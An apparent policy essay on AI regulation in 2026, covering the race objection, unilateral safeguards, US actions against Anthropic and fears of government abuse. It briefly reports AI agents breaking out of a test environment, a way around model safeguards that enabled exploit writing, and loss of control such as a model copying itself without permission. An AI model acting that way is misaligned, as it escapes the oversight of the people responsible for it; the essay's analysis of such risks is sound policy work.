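The same example can describe two rival states, each deciding whether to impose the safeguard on its own companies, with the numbers standing for security and prosperity instead of profit. If the numbers stay the same, each state again does better by skipping the safeguard, but no regulator above them can impose a fine. A treaty might partly replace the fine if each side could detect cheating and retaliate. Without a treaty, a state that imposes the safeguard alone falls from 6 to 3, while its rival rises from 6 to 10.

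US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

The objection is that AI rules shift power from the states that obey them to hostile states. AI gives a state military, intelligence and economic power, and rules slow down the companies that follow them. A hostile state will carry on developing AI, and if it signs an agreement to stop, it will cheat wherever nobody can check. On this view, the rules don't make the world safer either, because the dangerous systems still get built, and their builders are more likely to be hostile.

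Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, gives a careful version of this argument. He accepts rules on how people use AI, for example in hiring, lending or medicine, because a government can enforce them at home. He objects to limits on developing more capable models. He argues that a democracy with open research and working courts would genuinely and visibly comply with such limits, while an authoritarian state with secret programmes could choose whether to comply.

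He also doubts that a government acting in good faith could keep up the restraint for long. He thinks climate agreements have disappointed because the costs of cutting emissions are immediate and fall on identifiable groups, while the benefits are distant and shared even by countries that do nothing. Limits on AI would also put a country at a military disadvantage, and they would be harder to defend at home than limits on nuclear weapons, whose main use is mass destruction. A country that holds back AI gives up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, so doctors, farmers and patients would all have reasons to object.

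Koonin still wants governments to act. He would require frontier developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect them in confidence and demand fixes. He would spend more on resilience, including hardening critical infrastructure and securing model weights, the files of a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. He would also fund research into how models work internally and seek narrow international agreements on uses such as designing biological weapons. He regards keeping the United States at the frontier as a goal in itself.

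Ferguson's political forecast is the least certain part of his argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he cites polling in which 76 per cent of Americans thought AI needed regulation and almost 80 per cent of Trump voters wanted more of it. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025.

Koonin anticipates this reply, saying that the public is worried about energy and particular uses of AI and does not want the country to give up the frontier. That may be true, but a blocked data centre slows development whatever its opponents intended. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, published the month after his paper, shows that some people building frontier models want the means to slow down. But they asked for an international mechanism, so the statement does not resolve his doubts about acting alone.

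### Does dropping the rules make a country safer?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts national security as the goal and denies that deregulation serves it. Abiri uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety rules in order to win the race, and argues that it depends on three false assumptions:

- **Durable lead:** a burst of extra speed produces an advantage that rivals cannot quickly erase.
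- **Low drag:** safety rules slow developers so much that removing them yields a meaningful gain in speed.
- **Net security benefit:** being first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

Abiri cites the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models as evidence against a durable lead. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Falling costs, published research, leaked models and engineers who change jobs help followers catch up.

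These figures show that followers catch up quickly on standard tests, but they are less informative about how useful a lead is while it lasts. According to Ferguson, Anthropic's Mythos model found serious flaws in widely used software, and the company expected others to match it within six to 18 months. With a six-month lead, a state can use such a model to repair its own systems or break into its rival's. A short lead is also easier to lose. A six-month delay would erase a six-month lead, but it would matter much less to a country that was five years ahead.

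Abiri concedes that the sacrifice could be rational if being a year ahead brought decisive benefits. People who expect AI to speed up its own development think a year's lead might, because a small lead could then grow instead of shrinking. Abiri replies that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave the countries that complied a lasting advantage. But none of those technologies could improve itself, so the comparison is not conclusive.

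Abiri's evidence on drag comes mostly from other industries. The UK's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", a supervised trial for new products, which cut the time firms needed for authorisation by 40 per cent. The median US review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. IBM reported that common standards for tracing the origin of data cut the time it took to clear outside data by 58 per cent.

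This shows that good rules are faster than bad ones, but not that rules have no drawbacks. IBM was describing standards it adopted in its own data programme, so its example is weak evidence about legal duties. Even the improved drug review takes almost ten months, which may be longer than the United States' lead in AI. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do damage, and cites the 2010 US banking reforms, which raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

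China also regulates AI, which weakens the claim that rivals have no rules. Since 2023 it has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public, and regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. But the final rules dropped a general licensing requirement and kept strict controls on political content. The government evidently accepts delay to protect its own authority, but that is poor evidence that it would accept delay to reduce a danger it shares with the United States.

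To test the supposed security benefit, Abiri looks at three periods that Amodei described to the US Senate in 2023:

- **Near term (about a year):** the main dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Labels that record where an image came from, disclosure duties for platforms and liability would all help, and Abiri argues that they depend on regulation.
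- **Medium term (one to three years):** AI could help more people make biological weapons. Deregulation would weaken the testing of models and the screening of DNA orders, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.
- **Long term (beyond three years):** developers might lose control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. Racing leaves less time to prevent this, and there may be no chance to correct a mistake.

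The medium term has arrived, and the evidence on biology is still unclear. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. The long-term worry has gained some support since Abiri wrote, because OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

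Abiri concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play". That is good advice for two states that can stop together, but in the payoff table, a state that stops alone gets the worst result. Someone who makes the race objection can therefore agree that mutual deregulation is dangerous and still refuse to stop first. To answer them, Abiri needs to show that a safeguard is worth having even if the rival never adopts it.

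### Which safeguards are worth adopting alone

In the table, a state that skips the safeguard saves its cost of 3 and is better off by 2 in the competition, for a total benefit of 5. But it also suffers accidents from its own companies' models, which the table puts at 2. If the harm from those accidents were greater than 5, the state should adopt the safeguard whatever its rival does.

The figure of 2 left out the public's loss of 6 because that loss did not reduce any developer's profits. A government that cares about its citizens has to count that loss too. If the victims live in its own country, the harm at home is 8, and the government should impose the rule alone. A government indifferent to its citizens would still count only 2 and would skip the safeguard. Even for a well-meaning government, the case for acting alone weakens as more of the harm falls abroad.

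So a rule needs reciprocity when it costs a lot of speed and much of its benefit goes to other countries. Common proposals differ widely on both counts:

| Safeguard | Cost in speed | Value to a state that adopts it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or cap on training | High | It avoids accidents with its own new models, but a rival may overtake it |
| Testing before release | Some delay to release, though training can continue | It protects users at home from faults in the models tested |
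| Blocking help with biological weapons | Modest so far | High while its own models are the most capable, lower once attackers can use unprotected foreign ones |
| Security of model weights | Money and some inconvenience to researchers | It stops rivals from stealing what they would otherwise have to build |
| Confidential incident reports | Low | Other companies and agencies can fix the same weakness sooner |

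Securing model weights helps a state most when it faces a hostile rival. Training a frontier model is expensive, but copying one costs almost nothing, so a country that races ahead with poor security risks advancing its rival too. Developers have their own reasons to guard their weights, but they may spend too little because they consider the loss to their business and not to national security. Even a willing company may be unable to keep out the most capable state hackers. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against them is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

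Incident reporting is a small burden by comparison. If one developer's agents break out of a test environment, other developers need to know how, whatever China does. In September 2026 OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, and its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, told Axios that the lack of one was "the big issue". Publishing every detail could show rivals which weaknesses to exploit. Koonin's confidential records would avoid that, but would make it harder for the public to see whether the regulator acts on what it learns.

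Anthropic now makes a similar distinction in its own policy, which lists the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do separately from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The division is sensible, but a company that decides which safeguards go on which list has a reason to put the burdensome ones on the industry's. Likewise, a government that wants to avoid a burdensome rule can claim that it can adopt the rule only if its rivals do too. In both cases, outsiders should ask how much the safeguard would actually slow development.

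Testing before release is a good example. The US order of June 2026 asks some developers to submit powerful new models for voluntary review 30 days before releasing them, according to Ferguson. A month is a sixth of a six-month lead over rivals, but the review delays only the public release. In the meantime, the developer can keep training its next model and the armed forces can use the new one. A review that was open-ended or stopped training would be much harder to defend.

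The race objection is therefore strong against a long pause that one country imposes only on itself. Even then, it holds only if the rival carries on and the lost time matters more than the accidents avoided. The objection is weak against a duty to secure model weights or report incidents, and a government that believes it is in a race has more reason than most to require that weights be secured. Anyone who opposes these duties needs a different argument, such as that their burden would outweigh the harm they prevent at home, or that officials would abuse the powers needed to enforce them.

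## How the US government used discretionary powers over AI developers in 2026

In 2026 two US departments used national security powers against the AI developer Anthropic. The Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain in March, and the Commerce Department restricted access to its most capable models in June. Officials said they were protecting the country, while critics suspected them of punishing a company the administration disliked. By December the government also had a wider system for reviewing new models, most of it legally voluntary.

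### The Pentagon excludes Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

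In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

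Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to give up. These positions are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon mainly worried about depending on Anthropic, since an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to a customer that cannot replace it.

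Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic", whether or not it concerned defence. He made the formal determination on March 3 under two procurement laws, the older Section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

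The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says press reports linked that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

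Any army has reason to worry about a supplier that can stop supplying it. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government.

But the evidence that Anthropic could suddenly cut off the military was weak. The company showed that it could not alter or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems, or see what users typed into it, and the government did not rebut this. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use, and Michael's memo gave no reason to think those tests would miss tampering.

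### Two courts reach opposite conclusions

Anthropic sued in two courts in March. Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, exclusive power to review decisions under the 2018 law. Anthropic challenged everything else in the district court in northern California.

There, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026.

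On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, and relied on three pieces of evidence in particular:

- Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
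- He wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth had publicly announced the conclusion it was meant to support.
- On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of US lawsuits. On September 25 it upheld the designation, two to one.

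The majority held that the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The definition covers anyone who can manipulate a product to deny the customer a function, even with good intentions. Anthropic shapes what Claude will refuse to do each time it trains a new version, and the military cannot use old versions indefinitely. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean no more than arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this reading treats openly agreed licence terms as a security threat.

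Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws, but they also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Lin found that it had, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. Anthropic refused the term and criticised the demand in the same public statement, so the timing of the government's action fits both explanations.

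The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force and bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Lin ruled against the wider measures, including Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. On October 13 the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

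### The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter about Claude Mythos 5, which can find security flaws in software, and Claude Fable 5, the version Anthropic released to the public. The Commerce Department uses these letters to notify a company privately that it needs an export licence for particular transactions, even if the published rules do not require one. It has regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

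The June letter was far broader than usual. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Blocking users by nationality is much harder than blocking them by country, since someone who logs in from Chicago may be a Canadian citizen. Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

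According to press reports summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown, another US company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. The company said this would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

Lutnick's letter cited a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and another to stop exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel:

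- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely over the cloud was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access.
- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign persons of every nationality.

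On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the directive on June 30, and both models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

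Observers disagree about why Commerce acted. Just Security noted that it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, and that the Pentagon dispute had led some people to suspect deliberate targeting. Allies of the administration denied any connection between the action and the dispute, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

The government was also addressing a real danger. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* strongly criticizes the administration, but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that the public has little reason to trust this administration, given its record of punishing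 opponents.

Not every part of the government treated Anthropic as an enemy. In April, White House officials held what Anthropic called productive talks with Amodei about Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were reportedly starting to use it. This makes a coordinated campaign against the company less likely, though officials in one department may still have held a grudge. It is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's description of Anthropic as a hostile party.

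### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

On June 2, ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directs the NSA to assess the hacking abilities of new models against a classified benchmark and decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers are expected to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center.

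The order does not define a trusted partner or specify when anyone else may use the model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* therefore disputes press accounts of a 30-day wait before public release. Under its interpretation, the 30 days end when the partners get access, and the public might wait much longer or never get the model.

The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a supporting statute, and the order cites none.

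OpenAI nevertheless changed the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

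The Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing, meaning that the system is legally voluntary but developers cannot in practice release a model without official approval. It argues that because the government showed in June that it could take a model off the market within a day, other developers will now treat a request as an order, even when no law obliges them to comply.

The GPT-5.6 launch supports this argument but does not prove it, because OpenAI may have feared an export letter of its own or may have agreed that the model needed a cautious start. The Anthropic letter was also not a punishment for refusing the voluntary review, because the government had not yet set up that review. A clearer test would be how the government responded to a developer that declined a request and released its model anyway. The Brennan Center thinks developers already know they could face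 legal and financial retaliation for doing that.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework that the order had called for but did not publish it. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that they have done so.

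The next agreement was more public. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to turn the promises into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

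The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. By December 31, each company must set up a team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the date carries no penalty. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also agreed on January dates for control standards and board reviews.

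The accord gives officials less power over individual releases than the June order does, but it requires the public to trust the companies more. Each company must choose its own auditor before the January deadline for the standards, so an evasive company could look for a lenient one while it is still unclear what the auditor should check.

### A strategy of control, or improvisation?

Just Security's article on the June order describes it as part of a deliberate way of governing, which it calls the "Chokepoint State". The term builds on work by political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how some states control other parties' access to crucial points in economic or information networks. The article argues that Trump's administration uses such points at home to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules, while avoiding ordinary rulemaking and the courts.

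Leading AI developers might welcome a voluntary system if they and the government choose the trusted partners together. The developers would get official approval and a barrier against smaller rivals. Officials would gain influence over who can use the best models, without having to ask Congress for a law. Both sides may then prefer private deals to published rules, which would apply equally to companies without connections in the White House.

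The article came out before the June 12 letter, so later events partly test its argument. The letter showed that officials could close a chokepoint in an afternoon, and OpenAI's limited release to approved partners looks much like the system the article described. But the letter affected one of the leading developers that, according to the article, would benefit, and Commerce withdrew it after 18 days. The article also acknowledged that the order might come to nothing.

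The Brennan Center sees more chaos than strategy in the government's actions. The administration had cut a third of the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies responsible for setting up the tests. The order said only that Commerce should be consulted on the tests' design, yet Commerce restricted two models before any testing process could have begun. On this view, officials received an alarming report, had no established way to check it, and used whatever power was available.

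The legal history supports that view, because officials who had planned to control AI models through export law would probably have prepared a firmer legal basis than a rule about military intelligence in particular countries. Just Security's analysis of the letter also suggests that Commerce may have had to use one-off private orders because the administration had been unwilling to adopt broader safety rules.

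Improvisation better explains the June letter, since a narrower order could have met the same threat without shutting out American users. It explains the secrecy since August less well, because by then officials had had two months to write the framework. Both explanations can be true, since officials who improvise a power in an emergency learn that it works, and they or their successors can use it again for other reasons.

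### Why outsiders could not tell protection from punishment

Both episodes depended on officials' discretion. Officials need some discretion, because nobody can write a rule for every way around a model's safeguards. The problem in 2026 was that a vindictive official could have taken the same steps as an honest one and given the same reasons.

Secrecy was one cause. Commerce did not publish its letter when it sent it, so even specialist lawyers had to guess at the legal basis. Just Security's first analysis identified the right statute but discussed a power over weapons of mass destruction, which was not among the grounds the letter gave. Outsiders also could not examine the other company's warning, which may have been public-spirited or meant to hurt a competitor. The Pentagon dispute became much clearer once the lawsuit made Michael's memo and emails public.

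Some secrecy was justified, because publishing a method for bypassing the safeguards would have helped attackers. Officials could still have published the level of hacking ability that triggers a restriction. Mayer Brown similarly suggests that Commerce identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control on all models that have them.

A published threshold would help outsiders judge why officials restricted a model. In an example with invented figures, an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that officials want to punish a developer. Without a threshold, the observer expects honest officials to restrict the developer's model 50 per cent of the time and vindictive officials 60 per cent, so a restriction raises the observer's estimate only to 34 per cent. If the model falls well below a published threshold, honest officials would restrict it only 5 per cent of the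 time. Vindictive officials would still do so 60 per cent of the time, so a restriction raises the estimate to 84 per cent. If the model is well above the threshold, the motive matters less, because honest officials would have restricted it too.

Orders addressed to one company also hide whether the government's motive is protection or punishment. Anthropic said that other models had the same weaknesses. If so, an order covering all of them would have given better protection, but it would have been less effective as punishment because it would also have burdened companies the administration liked. Because Commerce wrote only to Anthropic, nobody could see how it treated similar models from other developers.

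Courts can sometimes uncover a motive, but they were slow and did not always look for one. Anthropic waited more than five months for a final ruling from Lin and more than six for one from the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit also read the 2018 law as making the company's motives irrelevant, and deferred heavily to the Secretary's judgement of the risk. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the Commerce letter, but Commerce withdrew the letter within three weeks. A request is even harder to challenge, because OpenAI had no order to appeal when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

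## The objection that AI rules would arm a hostile government

Even if rivals followed the rules, the government enforcing them might be hostile. A law meant to make AI safe could then give officials the control over the technology that they badly want. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in March 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, soon after the Pentagon moved to cut Anthropic off from military business.

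### Patel's argument

Patel's case against an AI regulator has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will do most of society's work, including the government's own. Patel expects AIs to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the military, the government and private firms within 20 years.
2. The terms people use for AI risks, such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk", are vague.
3. Governments stretch vague powers.
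4. So a regulator built specifically for AI would become a means of political control.

The stakes are high under the first premise because people have sometimes prevented disasters by disobeying, and a government staffed by obedient AIs would lose that protection. Patel's examples are the East German border guards who refused to shoot when the Berlin Wall fell, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged an apparent American missile attack to be a false alarm and broke protocol by not reporting it.

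AI also removes a practical limit on surveillance, which is that no agency has enough staff to watch everyone. Patel estimates that a model could process footage from all 100 million security cameras in the United States for a little over $30 billion a year. At one frame every ten seconds, each camera produces about 3.2 million frames a year. If a frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units in which a model processes text and images) and a million tokens cost 10 cents, that comes to about $315 per camera. Patel expects the price to fall tenfold every year, which would bring the total to about $300 million after two years.

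To illustrate the second premise, Patel imagines how an official might use the vocabulary of AI safety. The official could call a model "manipulative" for telling users that the administration's tariffs are misguided, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. If a developer trained a model to refuse unlawful orders, the official could call that an "autonomy risk".

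He supports the third premise with the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used that word to justify collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, arguing that some might be useful later. A secret court approved the programme, and it ran for years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013.

Patel does not expect governments to leave AI alone. He says the strongest objection to his view is that zero regulation of such a powerful technology is unrealistic, and he accepts that rules could help developers adopt safeguards that none of them could adopt alone. But he admits he does not know how to design a regulator that would not tempt a would-be despot. He would instead ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws that limit the government's own use of AI, especially for surveillance and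 censorship.

This alternative has weaknesses that follow from Patel's own argument. "Mass surveillance" is about as vague as "catastrophic risk", and he says that no government will call what it does mass surveillance. A ban on harmful uses also deters only people who fear punishment. It does little about a model that acts against its developer's wishes, or about competitors who skip safeguards because they are costly.

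### Broader versions of the objection

In 2024 some critics of regulation argued that governments would handle AI badly even without a would-be despot in charge. They said politicians have little reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, because most of the damage would fall outside their own country and after the next election, and much stronger reasons to build AI weapons and protect well-organised groups such as copyright holders. These critics expected rules to slow civilian AI and leave military AI alone, much as governments restricted nuclear power while racing to build nuclear weapons.

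They also warned that successful campaigns can backfire. American environmentalists won strong procedural laws in the 1970s, including the National Environmental Policy Act. The critics say the act now delays wind and solar farms, while oil and gas projects get exemptions.

One law that backfired does not show that most laws do. The Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals are strong counterexamples. A government can also regulate companies, arm itself, do both or do neither. Commercial developers do much of the basic research, so rules that slow them down may also slow military AI. And if people who worry about catastrophes stay out of politics, other lobbies will still write rules. That is a good reason to push for narrow rules, but public fear of AI may still help to pass bad ones.

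The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further than Patel. Its *Misalignment by design* argues that the greatest danger may be "government becoming more powerful through AI". AI makes it much cheaper to monitor people, classify them and predict what they will do, and a government that gains these abilities will face pressure to use them. The institute also counts subsidies, procurement and official guidance as regulation, because a government that pays for AI will try to shape it. In the institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, Clyde Wayne Crews adds that a future administration could use new AI governance bodies to enforce ideological conformity while appearing neutral.

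Crews would forbid federal agencies to subsidise or direct private AI, reduce the agencies' own use of AI, and ban its use in warrantless surveillance sweeps. For private harms, the Competitive Enterprise Institute relies on liability, insurance, contracts, and ordinary fraud and negligence law. This gives officials less discretion over releases than licensing would. But courts usually award damages after the harm, and a developer cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. The institute concedes that the country may have neglected to develop proper liability rules for dangerous new technologies.

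### Abuse without an AI law

The abuses that Patel cites did not depend on an AI law. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a procurement power that Patel says Congress meant for companies such as Huawei, and with the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950. In June the Commerce Department used export controls. Patel also lists other ways to hurt a company that resists the president, such as delaying permits for the power plants its data centres need or quietly telling government contractors to stop doing business with it. The government would have all these powers even if Congress never passed an AI law.

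Patel would reply that a law aimed at AI would be even more dangerous, and in one respect he is right. Officials who stretch an old law to cover AI risk losing in court and may have to back down. A regulator with clear authority to block releases could punish a critic more openly and for longer. Having no AI law therefore gives some protection, though much less than the objection assumes.

A good law could also restrict officials more than the present arrangement does. Dean Ball, who later became OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued this in June 2026 in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. He complained that there was no text or policy to analyse. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can reject a drug only for reasons set out in law. It must explain in writing what is wrong with the drug, and the company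 can appeal, first within the agency and then to the courts. Ball wants Congress to pass a technical law that binds both the AI industry and the government, though he does not want an AI agency identical to the FDA.

Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who has long called for more oversight of AI, argues that people can support regulation without having to accept whatever the government does (Wiblin, 2026). In his analogy, someone who supports a fire chief's power to close streets for public safety can still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes from people who want to pass.

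### Whether precise wording restrains officials

Lawmakers can make some criteria precise. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to the largest developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). An official cannot impose those duties on a small developer that criticizes the government by calling its model dangerous. But a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models. Carnegie pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the one in SB 53.

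Defining the danger itself is harder. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes letting the government block a model only if outside testing shows unacceptable risks in one of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. He also wants protection against political favouritism. These four areas are narrower than "threats to national security", but loss of control is close to the "autonomy risk" that worries Patel. A hostile official could still claim that a model is out of control because it refuses to spy on citizens. The law would have to define the risk by tested behaviour, such as a model copying itself to another computer without permission, and state that openly refusing a request does not count.

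In the lawsuits over Anthropic, the company won in California partly because one law covered sabotage by an "adversary". It lost in Washington partly because another law used the broader word "manipulate". These rulings support Patel's warning about vague terms, but they also suggest that narrower wording can restrain a government.

Judicial review is a weaker safeguard when it happens in secret. Judges approved the phone-records programme in closed proceedings. In 2015, after Snowden's leak made an open challenge possible, a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act did not authorise the programme. So a law that promises court review should give the developer a chance to answer the government's case, preferably in public.

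### Would private control be safer?

Companies, like government regulators, could misuse AI. If AIs come to do most of the work, whoever decides how they behave will have great power. At present a few companies make most of those decisions, and voters cannot remove their chief executives. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

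Patel agrees that it is strange to leave such a technology to private firms, but sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would do better. He likes the idea of developers writing different constitutions (documents that set out a model's values) for their models and letting customers choose between them. That gives some influence to customers but none to people who never use the product, even though they may suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic that it helps to cause.

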